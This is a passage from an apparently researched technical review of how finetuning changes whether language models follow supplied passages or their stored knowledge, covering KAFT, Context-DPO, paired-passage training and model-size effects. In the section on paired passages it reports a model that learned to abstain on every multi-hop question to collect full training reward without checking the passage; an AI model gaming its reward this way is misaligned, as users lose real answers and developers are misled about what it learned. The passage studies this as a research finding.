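Llama's five passes through the small dataset gave it more opportunity to overfit than GPT-4o's three. The learning rates aren't comparable, since OpenAI's setting is a multiplier on an unreported default. The models also come from different companies, which pretrained them on different data. Llama might have gained with three passes, or GPT-4o might have lost with five. A fair test of the effect of model size would finetune several models from one family in the same way.

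### Small models with known facts

Nobody can list exactly which facts a commercial model learned in training, so Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial *knowledge graph*, a network of entities joined by relations. A single fact links two entities, as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would. A two-hop fact chains two single facts, so adding "Paris is in France" would link the Eiffel Tower to France. Before any finetuning, the models answered more than 99% of held-out two-hop questions correctly, which shows they had already learned to combine two facts.

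The researchers then finetuned the models on two-hop questions that came with a false premise. Write *e* for the entity in the question, *f*₁ for the first lookup (landmark to city) and *f*₂ for the second (city to country). Without a premise, the answer is *f*₂(*f*₁(*e*)). If the premise replaces the result of one lookup with a new entity *t*, the correct answer becomes

$$
\text{answer}=\begin{cases}
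f_2(t) & \text{if the premise changes the first hop}\\
t & \text{if the premise changes the second hop}\\
f_2(f_1(e)) & \text{if the premise is unrelated}
\end{cases}
$$

The artificial entities have no real-world names, but the Eiffel Tower question shows how the three cases work.

| Premise | Hop changed | Correct country | Last entity in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | First | Italy | Rome |
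| Paris is in Italy | Second | Italy | Italy |
| Madrid is in Japan | None | France | Japan |

Finetuning quickly raised accuracy on related premises (the first two rows) to a high level, but accuracy on unrelated premises stayed poor across a range of learning rates. The training data contained the three cases in equal shares to discourage shortcuts.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models still learned a shortcut, letting the premise override stored knowledge whether or not the premise applies. In the crudest version, the model copies the entity at the end of the premise, which gives the right answer for "Paris is in Italy" but the wrong one for "Madrid is in Japan".

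But copying alone can't explain high accuracy on both kinds of related premise. A model that only copied would answer "Rome" in the first row, where the question asks for a country, and if the two kinds were equally common, it would get only half of the related questions right. The researchers combine the two kinds as "related", which makes it harder to tell how much of the accuracy comes from copying. If the models did well on both, they must also have learned to look up the country of a newly supplied city. They would then be using a broader shortcut, which is to assume that every premise matters and work out an answer from it.

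The hard part is recognising when a premise is relevant. The question about the Eiffel Tower never mentions Paris, so to see that "Paris is in Italy" matters and "Madrid is in Japan" doesn't, a model has to recall which city the tower is in and compare it with the one in the premise. A model that assumes the premise always applies can skip this step and still answer two-thirds of the training examples correctly. Training penalises the assumption on the remaining third, but the model could reduce that penalty by memorising those answers, which wouldn't help it with new questions. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why a balanced dataset wasn't enough.

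The same habit could be behind the loss on SQuAD that Goyal and colleagues saw after adding counterfactual examples.

### Ruling out simple forgetting

The failures on unrelated premises might have a simpler explanation. Finetuning might have damaged the stored facts, or the models might have failed because the questions now began with a premise. To test this, Yamin and colleagues finetuned models only on questions with unrelated premises, which kept the new format but never affected the answer. Accuracy on unrelated premises rose to almost 100%.

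So a model loses these facts when it has to override its knowledge on some questions and use it on others. Neither the new format nor further training in general causes the loss.

The control does not rule out the possibility that training on related premises weakens some of the model's stored facts. The correct answers in that training contradict what the model learned earlier, whereas a model trained only on unrelated premises can learn to ignore the premise, and nothing in its training contradicts the stored facts. The model trained on related premises may therefore be losing knowledge as well as misusing it. Asking the finetuned models the same questions without a premise would show whether knowledge had been lost. If they still answered "France", the knowledge would be intact and only its use would have changed.

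Whether a finetuned model still holds the facts matters to developers, because a model that does might recover with a better prompt or a little more training, while overwritten facts would have to be learned again.

### Counterfactual examples in pretraining

The models did much better when their pretraining data included false premises. Yamin and colleagues added counterfactual examples for 20% of the links in the knowledge graph. They tested one version in which a special token marked these examples and one in which nothing distinguished them from ordinary facts. Models trained on either version reached good accuracy on unrelated premises and nearly 100% on related ones, and those trained on the marked version reached these levels faster.

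A marker plausibly helps because it identifies the kind of problem before the model answers. Wang, Bai and colleagues got a similar benefit during instruction tuning by marking context-dependent requests. A retrieval system could easily add such a marker because it tracks which text it fetched, but the marker would not show whether that text was false or even useful.

But the models learned ordinary facts more slowly when the pretraining data included counterfactual examples, even marked ones. The researchers suspect that the two kinds of example pull the weights in opposing directions. Slower learning is less serious than permanent loss because longer training may make up for it, but pretraining is already the most expensive stage of building a large model. Most developers start from a model someone else has pretrained, so they could not use this remedy.

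It is also unclear how well the result would carry over to a large model. Each artificial premise changes exactly one link, and no question needs more than two links. Pretraining text contains plenty of fiction, hypotheticals and mistakes, so a large language model has had some training on false premises before finetuning. GPT-4o's gain on irrelevant premises shows that finetuning doesn't always produce the shortcut.

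### Training on the reasoning, or only on the result

Yamin and colleagues' templates ask for a yes or no, and such a short answer gives a model little guidance on how to reach it. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples of a different kind of what-if question with the reasoning written out, and the models still relied on shortcuts.

Their questions are about short computer programs that use a number hidden from the model. Suppose a program multiplies its input by this number, and it returned 12 when the input was 3. What would it have returned for 5? The model has to infer that the hidden number is 4, keep it fixed, and calculate 20 from the new input. The real programs have branches, and several values of the hidden number may fit the same observation, so the scores below give partial credit for finding some of the valid answers.

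The researchers finetuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model. They also trained the same starting models with reinforcement learning, in which each model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answers were exactly right. All the programs used in training had if-else branches. Programs with while loops, which repeat a step until a condition fails, appeared only in the tests.

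| Model | If-else: original | If-else: finetuned | If-else: reinforcement learning | While: original | While: finetuned | While: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.3 | 62.7 | 34.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 3B | 32.1 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| 7B | 38.8 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 11.2 |

Supervised finetuning raised scores by 37 to 43 points on the familiar kind of program. The two larger models got worse on while loops, so losses on unfamiliar questions aren't limited to the smallest models. When the researchers read the solutions, they found that finetuned models often stopped inferring the hidden number once that became difficult. Some assumed a value, such as 3, and continued.

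On programs with three hidden numbers, which were also absent from the training data, supervised finetuning raised all three models' scores by 3 to 12 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by 16 to 23. The abstract's claim that supervised finetuning lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is therefore too strong for the programming results. On math word problems, which differed more from the training data, supervised finetuning did not transfer, while reinforcement learning improved all three models.

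Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so weight updates alone do not explain these failures. Vashishtha and colleagues think reinforcement learning leads models to learn the general strategy, while supervised finetuning leads them to memorise a shallow version of it. However, the premises in their programs do not contradict any fact the model has memorised. A model trained this way might become good at inferring hidden numbers and still wrongly tell a user that Big Ben would be in Italy if Paris were.

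## Training mixtures meant to protect clean inputs

The losses on clean inputs may come from poor training data rather than from finetuning itself. Goyal and colleagues, for example, saw accuracy on SQuAD fall by 14 points after finetuning on data in which every passage added from Natural Questions was false. That part of the data never rewarded the model for agreeing with its memory. A better mixture would also include passages that agree with the model's memory and passages it should ignore.

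In 2022, Li and colleagues built such a mixture for a method they call knowledge-aware finetuning (KAFT). Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM followed false passages 24 times as well after KAFT as after ordinary finetuning, and its results on regular passages were similar with either method. If that result holds generally, developers can avoid the trade-off by choosing better training examples.

### Four contexts and a target for each

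| Context supplied | Target answer | Label the model must add |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and true | The correct answer | "from context" |
| Counterfactual | The false answer in the context | "from context" |
| Irrelevant | The original model's own answer | "irrelevant context" |
| None | The original model's own answer | "empty context" |

The labels let a developer see whether the model treated the context as relevant.

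The researchers used a language model to help write the false versions. One passage reports that ministers disbanded the Warsaw Pact at a meeting in Hungary. The model generated "Russia" as a plausible fake answer, and the researchers replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with it.

The irrelevant contexts include random passages and harder ones on the same topic as the question. One question asks how British art has survived in Normandy, while the passage describes Norman art in Britain. Google's T5 XXL model copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage after ordinary finetuning, but after KAFT it answered "In museums" and labelled the context irrelevant.

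Based on the published sampling weights, about half of the training examples have a relevant, true context, and about 5% have a false one. The rest have an irrelevant context or none.

The main baseline is *noisy finetuning*, which sets the correct answer as the target whether or not the passage supports it. Most question-answering datasets work this way. Li and colleagues also compared KAFT with the original models, with finetuning on relevant passages alone, with KAFT without its false examples, and with UnifiedQA, which another group had finetuned on 20 question-answering datasets.

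Noisy finetuning can teach a model to ignore its context. Suppose the passage is about Thai cookery, the question asks for Thailand's capital, and the target is "Bangkok". The passage doesn't help answer the question, so a model that doesn't know the capital can lower its loss only by memorising it. KAFT uses a target that doesn't require the model to memorise anything new.

### What the factor of 24 compares

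The factor of 24 comes from TriviaQA passages that the researchers altered to state a false answer. The test is hard because they chose questions that all five original models could answer from memory. No model can follow more than 100% of the passages, so PaLM must have followed about 4% at most after noisy finetuning, and much of the ratio reflects this low baseline. On irrelevant passages, the finetuned PaLM avoided copying 6 times as well as the noisy version, but only 1.6 times as well as the original model.

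The claim of similar results on regular contexts also comes from comparing KAFT with noisy finetuning, so it doesn't show how much finetuning itself lowers scores on clean inputs. The clean test used questions from TriviaQA, one of KAFT's training datasets. The result is good evidence that a small share of false examples doesn't have to lower scores on a familiar kind of clean question. CUB's test was harder because its finetuned models had not trained on any of the three test datasets.

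A less prominent experiment gives better evidence that the data is at fault. Li and colleagues trained models on no false examples and varied only how often the passage failed to support the target answer. The table gives the share of false passages that each model followed, starting with the model trained on the noisiest data.

| Training data, all without false examples | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
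| Noisy finetuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, counting any passage that contains the answer as relevant | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, with a stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, with the stricter test and without TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

The TriviaQA passages came from a retrieval system, and many mention the answer without supporting it. If the answer is Bangkok, a passage about the city's temples would pass the loose test, which only checks that the answer appears. It would fail the strict test, which also checks the passage's overlap with the question and uses a second model to judge whether the passage entails the answer. Dropping TriviaQA from the training mixture altogether worked best, even though the test questions came from it.

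PaLM 62B more than tripled its context reliance without training on any false passages. A developer who cleans the data first might need few false examples, with less risk of training the model to rely too little on its memory. Li and colleagues removed examples whose context didn't support the answer, which complements Goyal and colleagues' removal of examples whose context the model didn't need. The comparison covers only conflicting inputs, so it doesn't show how cleaner data affects performance on clean inputs.

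Yamin and colleagues did not settle whether training on false premises overwrites the facts a model has stored. Li and colleagues partly answered this question with KAFT. They asked their finetuned models the training questions again with no passage and counted how often the models gave the false answers from training. The rate rose by at most 1.1 points in any model, and in PaLM 540B it rose from 0.6% to 0.7%. The models had not memorised the false answers, although some could still have lost the true ones.

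### Why CUB's version did worse

CUB adapted this recipe, and on clean Wikipedia passages it lowered the scores of all three instruction-tuned models and raised those of all five base models. KAFT's T5 and PaLM models were also plain pretrained models, so the two studies agree on models without instruction tuning. Prior instruction tuning is therefore an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but neither study tested it directly. Li and colleagues did not apply KAFT to instruction-tuned models, and Hagström and colleagues tested the two kinds of model in different formats. A direct test would finetune both versions of one model on the same examples, then score each with and without the chat format.

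The share of false examples can't explain the difference, because CUB's mixture had about the same share (6%) and more clean examples. But the mixtures differ in other ways that could matter, such as format. Many of KAFT's false examples are question-answering passages, while CUB's are all sentences to complete.

KAFT also teaches some abstention. When the researchers collected the original model's answers, they encouraged it to say that it didn't know, and they kept "unsure" as the target for questions where it did. By the published weights, about 5% of the examples have this target. CUB used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so its irrelevant and empty contexts never had "unsure" as a target. That may partly explain why its finetuned models stopped answering "None" on the fact-checking dataset, but it would not explain their losses on clean Wikipedia passages.

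KAFT has a practical drawback too. Because some targets are the original model's own answers, a developer has to rebuild the dataset for every new model. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not try, generating these targets during training. For an irrelevant context, the loss would be

$$L = \text{CE}\big(M'(c+q),\ \text{sg}[M'(q)]\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model's answer with the passage matches its answer without it. The sg (stop-gradient) treats the answer without the passage as a fixed target in each update, so the gradient flows only through the answer with the passage. The target still changes between updates as the model changes, and nothing in this loss keeps it correct, so a model could become perfectly consistent while its answers got worse.

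### Examples with context, without it, or both

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, EACL 2026) tested the simpler choice of whether to include contexts in the training data at all. It finetuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 29,000 instruction examples, once with relevant passages and once without.

Models finetuned with passages scored 12 to 21 points higher on conflicting Natural Questions inputs than models finetuned without them, although none of the training passages were deliberately false. On nine datasets with ordinary contexts, the models finetuned with passages scored higher in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions include large drops of 9.6 points for Llama 2 on T-REx, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, and 5.8 points for Qwen on HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one passage. Both versions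 were finetuned, so the comparison does not establish whether either did better than the original model.

Whether the loss covered only the answer or also the passage made a bigger difference than the passages themselves. The table gives scores in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Finetuning | Conflicting NQ | SQuAD | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | 60.7 | 64.9 | 48.0 |
| With passages, loss on the answer only | 72.1 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
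| With passages, loss on the passage and the answer | 33.6 | 54.5 | 42.9 |

The last two rows use the same examples, yet they differ by more than 38 points on conflicting inputs and 14 points on SQuAD. Lee and colleagues suggest that computing the training loss on the passages forces the model to store them in its weights, whereas computing it only on the answers teaches the model to use the passage it is given. A developer who mistakenly included the passages in the loss could easily conclude that finetuning itself harms reading comprehension.

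Models trained with passages do worse when they have to answer from memory. Lee and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share with a passage from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. A higher share generally improved answers to questions with a passage and slightly worsened answers to questions without one. An even split gave the best balance between the two.

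Keeping two models worked better still. A simple router sent questions with a passage to the model trained with passages, and the rest to the other model. Averaged over questions with and without passages, this scored 56.7, while the best single model trained on a mixture scored 55.6. With LoRA, the scores were 54.5 and 53.0. These gains are small, but with LoRA the two models can share their original weights, so keeping both takes little extra memory.

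The router protects questions that arrive without a passage. It does not improve the trade-off between clean and conflicting inputs, since both come with a passage and go to the same model. A question paired with an irrelevant search result would also go to the model trained with passages. Lee and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that contexts are reliable and relevant.

They also trained models on false answers, with and without matching false passages. The models trained without passages lost more of their earlier knowledge and memorised more of the falsehoods. That fits the low memorisation rates in KAFT, since a model can take a false answer from the passage without changing its stored knowledge.

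### Two contexts for each question

Even a balanced mixture can teach a shortcut if the model can guess the kind of context from the kind of question. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* with questions that a passage either does or doesn't answer. They want a model to say "I don't know" when the passage is insufficient, whereas Li and colleagues want it to answer from memory.

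Each insufficient passage was made from a sufficient one with as little change as possible. For *multi-hop* questions, which need several facts, an unrelated passage replaced one of the supporting passages. For *single-hop* questions, a language model removed the sentence containing the answer or made it vague.

They trained the models by reinforcement learning. When the passage was sufficient, the reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. When it was insufficient, the reward was +1 for abstaining and −1 for any answer. In two runs, all the sufficient passages were paired with one kind of question and all the insufficient ones with the other. In a third, each question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the right response, in percent.

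| Training data | Multi-hop: answered correctly | Multi-hop: abstained correctly | Single-hop: answered correctly | Single-hop: abstained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 43.4 | 73.4 | 54.6 |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 81.8 | 36.6 | 32.3 | 98.6 |
| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 0.0 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 16.8 |
| Both passages for every question | 76.4 | 81.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |

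In the third row, the model answered no multi-hop questions correctly, down from 74% before training. It had apparently learned to recognise multi-hop questions and abstain, which let it earn full reward in training without checking whether the passage was sufficient. When each question appears with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage, the model can't determine the right response from the question alone and has to use the passage.

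The same flaw may have affected CUB. Its false examples were all sentences to complete, so a model could learn to follow false contexts only in that format. This would fit the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which improved on conflicts in a sentence-completion test but got worse on conflicts in Wikipedia passages. Hagström and colleagues did not test for this shortcut, and it would not by itself explain the losses on clean passages.

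Zhang and colleagues also used ConFiQA to test the models trained on paired passages. This dataset has a true and a false passage for each question, and none of its questions were in the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage before and after training.

| Model | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.5 → 85.8 | 29.6 → 47.0 |
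| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.7 → 85.7 | 18.2 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.6 → 81.3 | 36.9 → 40.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76.6 → 79.4 | 40.2 → 41.7 |

All four models followed false passages more often, though they had not trained on any, and three of the four also improved on true passages. The two Llama models were already instruction-tuned, so such models don't necessarily get worse on clean inputs. But both the training method and the data differ from CUB's, and reinforcement learning may account for some of the improvement.

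Qwen3 4B is the exception, losing 4.3 points on true passages. Its abstention rate on those passages rose from 8.2% to 13.7%, so the loss probably comes from abstaining too often.

The proportion of sufficient passages matters as well as the pairing. Models trained only on insufficient passages almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. When all the training passages were sufficient, both Llama models answered every question whose passage was insufficient. An even mix scored at or near the top for all three models in this experiment, but the scoring favours an even mix because it gives credit only when a model handles both versions of a question properly. A developer whose users rarely supply an insufficient passage might prefer more answerable examples. Lee and colleagues' study also uses a half-and-half mix, but of examples with a passage and examples without one.

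Paired training left the models' general ability mostly intact. Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.6 points on MATH500, a math test, and changed by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Qwen3 4B lost 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.2 3B lost 6.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, but that drop is more likely to be noise because the test has only 198 questions. The researchers call the results comparable to the original models', which is fair for most of the scores.

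### Rewarding the faithful answer over the remembered one

Preference training uses a different kind of pair, two answers to the same passage. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA and used its false passages for this training. In one example, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and name Željko Komšić as the president of the United States. The question is who leads the country Moore is a citizen of. The preferred response gives Komšić, with reasoning based on the passages, and the rejected one gives Charles III, with reasoning based on real facts.

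For an input *x*, a preferred response *y*ᵂ and a rejected response *y*ᴸ, DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^W)-r(y^L)\,]\big), \qquad r(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

*π*_θ is the model in training and *π*_ref is the original model, so *r* measures how much more likely training has made a response. *σ* is the logistic function, and *β* controls how far the trained model may drift from the original. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of *r*. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the faithful response more likely, or just by making the remembered one less likely.

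Bi and colleagues compared this method with supervised finetuning on the faithful responses and with the prompt that combines Bob's opinion with an instruction. The table shows the percentage of faithful answers to ConFiQA's single-hop questions.

| Model | Original | Bob + instruction | Supervised finetuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
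| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The prompt beat supervised finetuning on three of the four models, and preference training beat both on all four. Bi and colleagues conclude that supervised finetuning fails to generalise, but this may have been a weak training run. The finetuning raised these scores by at most 1.7 points even though it used the same kind of question, and other studies have changed models far more with supervised finetuning on conflicts.

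The main paper tests the use of context only with altered passages or false edits, so a developer can't infer from its large gains what happens on clean inputs. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy without a passage, changed by at most 2.2 points. This suggests the models can still recall facts when they have no passage, but it doesn't establish whether they accept a true one. Every rejected response in training was the factually correct one, so the models may have learned to avoid their remembered answers whenever they see a passage.

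Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively validated the method in typical retrieval systems. They could easily have run a first check, because ConFiQA includes the original passages that Zhang and colleagues later used for that purpose. Adding some of those passages to the training data, with the true answer preferred, would also penalise a model for avoiding its memory indiscriminately.

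### Losses outside question answering

Finetuning a chatbot only on passages and questions can also damage its other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) finetuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, to answer questions from passages and summarise news articles. Its score for following ordinary instructions, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 0.79 to 0.49 out of 1.

The score fell partly because the new training data had taught the model to give shorter answers. Among answers of similar length before and after finetuning, the score still fell by 22%.

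Mixing ordinary instruction examples into the same training brought the score back to 0.75. The model's faithfulness to its passages barely changed, falling from 0.82 to 0.80 on summaries and free-form answers and staying at 0.92 on short answers copied from the text. So most of the drop came from leaving ordinary instruction examples out of the training data. CUB's training mixture also lacks them, and adding some would be an easy way to test whether their absence contributed to the losses in its instruction-tuned models.

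Wu and colleagues improved on the plain mixture by having the model write several answers to each of 8,000 training examples and training on the one that automatic judges scored highest. Training on a more selective set of 2,000 examples did better still, scoring 0.77 for following instructions and 0.92 for faithfulness on summaries and free-form answers. They used the same automatic faithfulness measures to help choose the training answers and to grade the result, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the judges. For short answers, the faithfulness score checks only whether the answer appears in the passage, so a wrong name from the passage would also pass.

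Another approach keeps the ordinary instruction data and adds Wang and colleagues' special tag to the examples that depend on the user's text. They identify these examples by how much attention a model pays to that text while it processes the response. For a response *Y* and the user's text *X*, the score is

$$s(Y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_h\sum_{x\in X}\text{Att}_h(y,x)$$

Att_h(*y*, *x*) is the attention that head *h* gives to token *x* when it processes token *y*. For each token in the response, the formula takes the attention from the head that attends most to the user's input, then averages these values over the response. An example that scores above 0.6 gets the tag. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM scored that high.

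Wang and colleagues argue that whether an example needs its context depends on what the model already knows. But they scored every dataset with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and used the same tags to train models of up to 8 billion. A larger model knows more, so it probably didn't need the context for some of the tagged examples.

The tag still helped on clean passages. It raised accuracy on SQuAD by 0.2 to 2.9 points over finetuning on the same data without tags, in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The study did not test false passages, so whether the tag helps on conflicting inputs remains open.

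On MT-Bench, which tests ordinary conversation and has GPT-4 rate replies out of 10, scores rose for six of the nine combinations and fell for three. The largest fall, from 6.49 to 5.74, was for Llama 2 7B finetuned on ShareGPT, the dataset with the lowest proportion of context-dependent examples. The researchers suspect that the model may learn to associate the tag with other features of the tagged examples, such as writing style, especially when those examples are few and differ a lot from the rest. They used the tag in every test in this comparison, including MT-Bench. A deployed system could leave it off when the user supplies no document, which might avoid the loss.

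## How the trade-off changes with model size

A training mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one, because the large model can answer more of the training questions from memory. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by finetuning five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on the same questions. Training with relevant documents made every size depend more on its context, and on misleading contexts the largest model changed almost as much as the smallest. Size made a bigger difference on clean inputs, where training with irrelevant documents lowered the smallest model's score by 13 points but did not lower the largest model's.

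### Eight sentences, and how many are on topic

The models have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The questions come from the law, health, economics and psychology sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In each subject, the researchers finetuned the models with LoRA on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

The experiment puts eight "documents" before every training question and varies how many are on topic: none, four or all eight. Each document is a single sentence written by a Google Gemini model, and eight of them usually total less than 230 tokens. The paper's subtitle, "Long-Context Training Undermines Parametric Knowledge", therefore fits its separate pretraining experiments better than this one, which varies the relevance of the context but not its length.

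One question is which condition is most likely to produce symptoms similar to anxiety, and the answer is hyperthyroidism. An on-topic sentence is about an overactive thyroid producing too much hormone, while an off-topic one, taken from economics, is about firms copying a dominant competitor's prices. For testing, the researchers also had Gemini write misleading sentences, such as one saying that long-term malaise may be mistaken for anxiety.

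The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four subjects. The last three columns are for finetuned models, labelled by the number of on-topic sentences in training.

| Model | Context in the test | Untuned | None on topic | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Supporting | 60.7 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| 0.6B | No context | 23.4 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 0.6B | Misleading | 15.3 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
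| 4B | Supporting | 82.2 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| 4B | No context | 50.0 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| 4B | Misleading | 34.6 | 39.0 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| 14B | Supporting | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 14B | No context | 63.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |
| 14B | Misleading | 36.9 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |

Going from no on-topic sentences to eight raised accuracy with supporting context and lowered it in the other two tests, at all five sizes.

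| Model | Supporting | No context | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +26.1 | −5.4 | −16.7 |
| 1.7B | +11.1 | −3.6 | −14.5 |
| 4B | +6.6 | −5.3 | −16.7 |
| 8B | +5.6 | −1.7 | −18.0 |
| 14B | +3.5 | −6.3 | −14.5 |

The 8B model's drop without context was not statistically significant. Based on the percentages, the test appears to have had about 600 questions in total, so each average has a standard error of up to two points. Small differences between model sizes are therefore weak evidence that size matters.

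Uzunoglu and colleagues measure dependence on context by how much more accurate a model is with supporting sentences than with misleading ones. On-topic training widened this gap by 42.8 points in the smallest model and 18.0 in the largest, the 14B. This doesn't show that the largest model is much harder to train to depend on context, because nearly all of the difference comes from the supporting contexts, where it already scored 86.3% and had little room to improve. With misleading contexts, the effect of training differed by only about two points between the two models.

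The comparison also depends on the baseline. Models trained only on off-topic sentences learned to rely less on context, as Li and colleagues' models did when trained on passages that did not support the answer. Models trained on on-topic sentences did not learn this, which accounts for part of the change in the second table. Compared with the untuned models, training on eight on-topic sentences lowered accuracy without context by 0.2 points for the 0.6B model and 5.1 points for the 14B model. The drop in the table for the smallest model is therefore mostly a missed gain, while the largest model became less accurate than it was before training.

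A mixed context avoids some of that loss. Compared with using eight on-topic sentences, using four gave the 14B model the same 89.8% score on supporting contexts and a score 3.9 points higher with no context. Every example in this mixture includes both distractors and useful text, which resembles what a retrieval system returns.

### A loss that other studies would count as a gain

The study scores answers by whether they are true, so the 14B model's 14.5-point loss on misleading contexts counts as harm. If answers were scored by whether they match the context, as in CUB, most of that loss could appear as a gain in context reliance.

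Under that second rule, the experiment shows no trade-off between conflicting and clean inputs. At every size, the tuned model did better than the untuned one when the context was right and followed the context more when it was wrong, without any false examples in training. Lee and colleagues had also increased reliance on context with ordinary passages. The losses came on questions with no context.

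The two rules are not exact opposites here, though. The researchers told Gemini to steer the reader towards a particular wrong answer without mentioning any of the options. The sentence about malaise does not entail an answer, so Li and colleagues would not call it a relevant context. The published accuracy figures also count all wrong answers together, although only the intended one would count as following the context.

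Misleading context also doesn't always conflict with the model's memory. Without context, the untuned 0.6B model answers 23.4% of the questions correctly, some of them by guessing. For most of the questions it gets wrong, it had no correct belief that the misleading sentences could contradict. The untuned 14B model answers 63.5% correctly, so many more of its misleading inputs contradict a correct belief.

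The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In law, on-topic training cut the 14B model's accuracy with misleading context from 24.0% to 4.4%, while in economics accuracy fell only from 55.9% to 47.4%. Without context, the untuned model was much weaker in law, answering 38.3% of questions correctly, compared with 74.3% in economics. This pattern is consistent with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models resist context more on well-known subjects.

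### Why useful context might leave less in the weights

Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its weights when the context already supplies it. If the sentences about the thyroid make "hyperthyroidism" easy to predict, the loss is already low, and memorising the link between hyperthyroidism and anxiety would reduce it only slightly. They call this the Information Abundance Paradox. They call the resulting behaviour *context addiction*, meaning that the model performs well with useful context and poorly when the context is missing or wrong.

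A proof supports the idea. To reach a given error rate, a model must hold some minimum amount of information about the task in its weights, and the proof shows that this minimum cannot rise as the context gets longer. If the longer context contains the shorter one, the model can ignore the extra text and do exactly what it did before, so its weights need to hold no more information. If the extra text helps, they may need to hold less.

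The proof shows only what is possible. The minimum may stay the same, for instance when the added text is useless. Even when it falls, the proof doesn't guarantee that an optimiser will find weights that hold only the minimum, and a model could both use the context and memorise the fact. The finetuning experiment also doesn't meet the proof's condition, because its on-topic sentences replace the off-topic ones instead of being added to them.

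The weights that change during training give more direct evidence. Researchers often associate stored facts with a transformer's feed-forward layers rather than its attention layers. In all 20 combinations of model and subject, finetuning with on-topic context shifted the updates towards the attention layers, compared with finetuning on questions alone. In the three smallest models, training only the attention layers gave scores 2.2 to 9.0 points higher with supporting context, and 5.9 to 12.0 points lower with misleading context, than training only the feed-forward layers.

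That experiment fits the claim that training can make a model depend on its context. The claim that models trained with context store less knowledge is harder to establish, because the test questions were not in the training set. Memorising the training facts would usually help a model little on new questions. A tendency to rely on the context or on memory is more likely to carry over. The 14B model's loss without context may therefore come from using its knowledge less well, not from holding less of it. Lee and colleagues do not separate these two possibilities when they conclude that models trained with context store and use less parametric knowledge.

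Training with useful context does not always make a model depend on it. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on simple puzzles, each with worked examples in its context. On tasks such as flipping every bit in a string of zeros and ones, more examples made the models more dependent on them, so that they followed the examples even when these showed a wrong rule. On digit-by-digit arithmetic, the number of examples made no difference to this dependence. The researchers suggest that models come to depend on examples only when using them is easier than learning the rule.

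### Code completion at 3B and 7B

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (June 2026), Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues found a clearer difference between two model sizes, though on a less similar task. They finetuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to fill gaps in computer code, given the code before and after each gap. Without this finetuning, such models sometimes invent plausible names like `df.remove_nulls()`, a function that the library being used does not have.

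The researchers had stronger models produce millions of these errors, but for the main finetuning run they used only developers' real code, with about 100,000 examples. They trained both model sizes on the same data with the same settings, updating every weight.

*Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso et al., 2026) introduced the main test, a benchmark that targets invented names. The other tests in the table measure ordinary code completion. Each score is the percentage of completions that exactly match the original code, and the table gives scores from before and after finetuning. For the trimmed columns, the researchers cut each completion to the number of lines in the correct one before scoring it.

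| Test | 3B | 7B | 3B, trimmed | 7B, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
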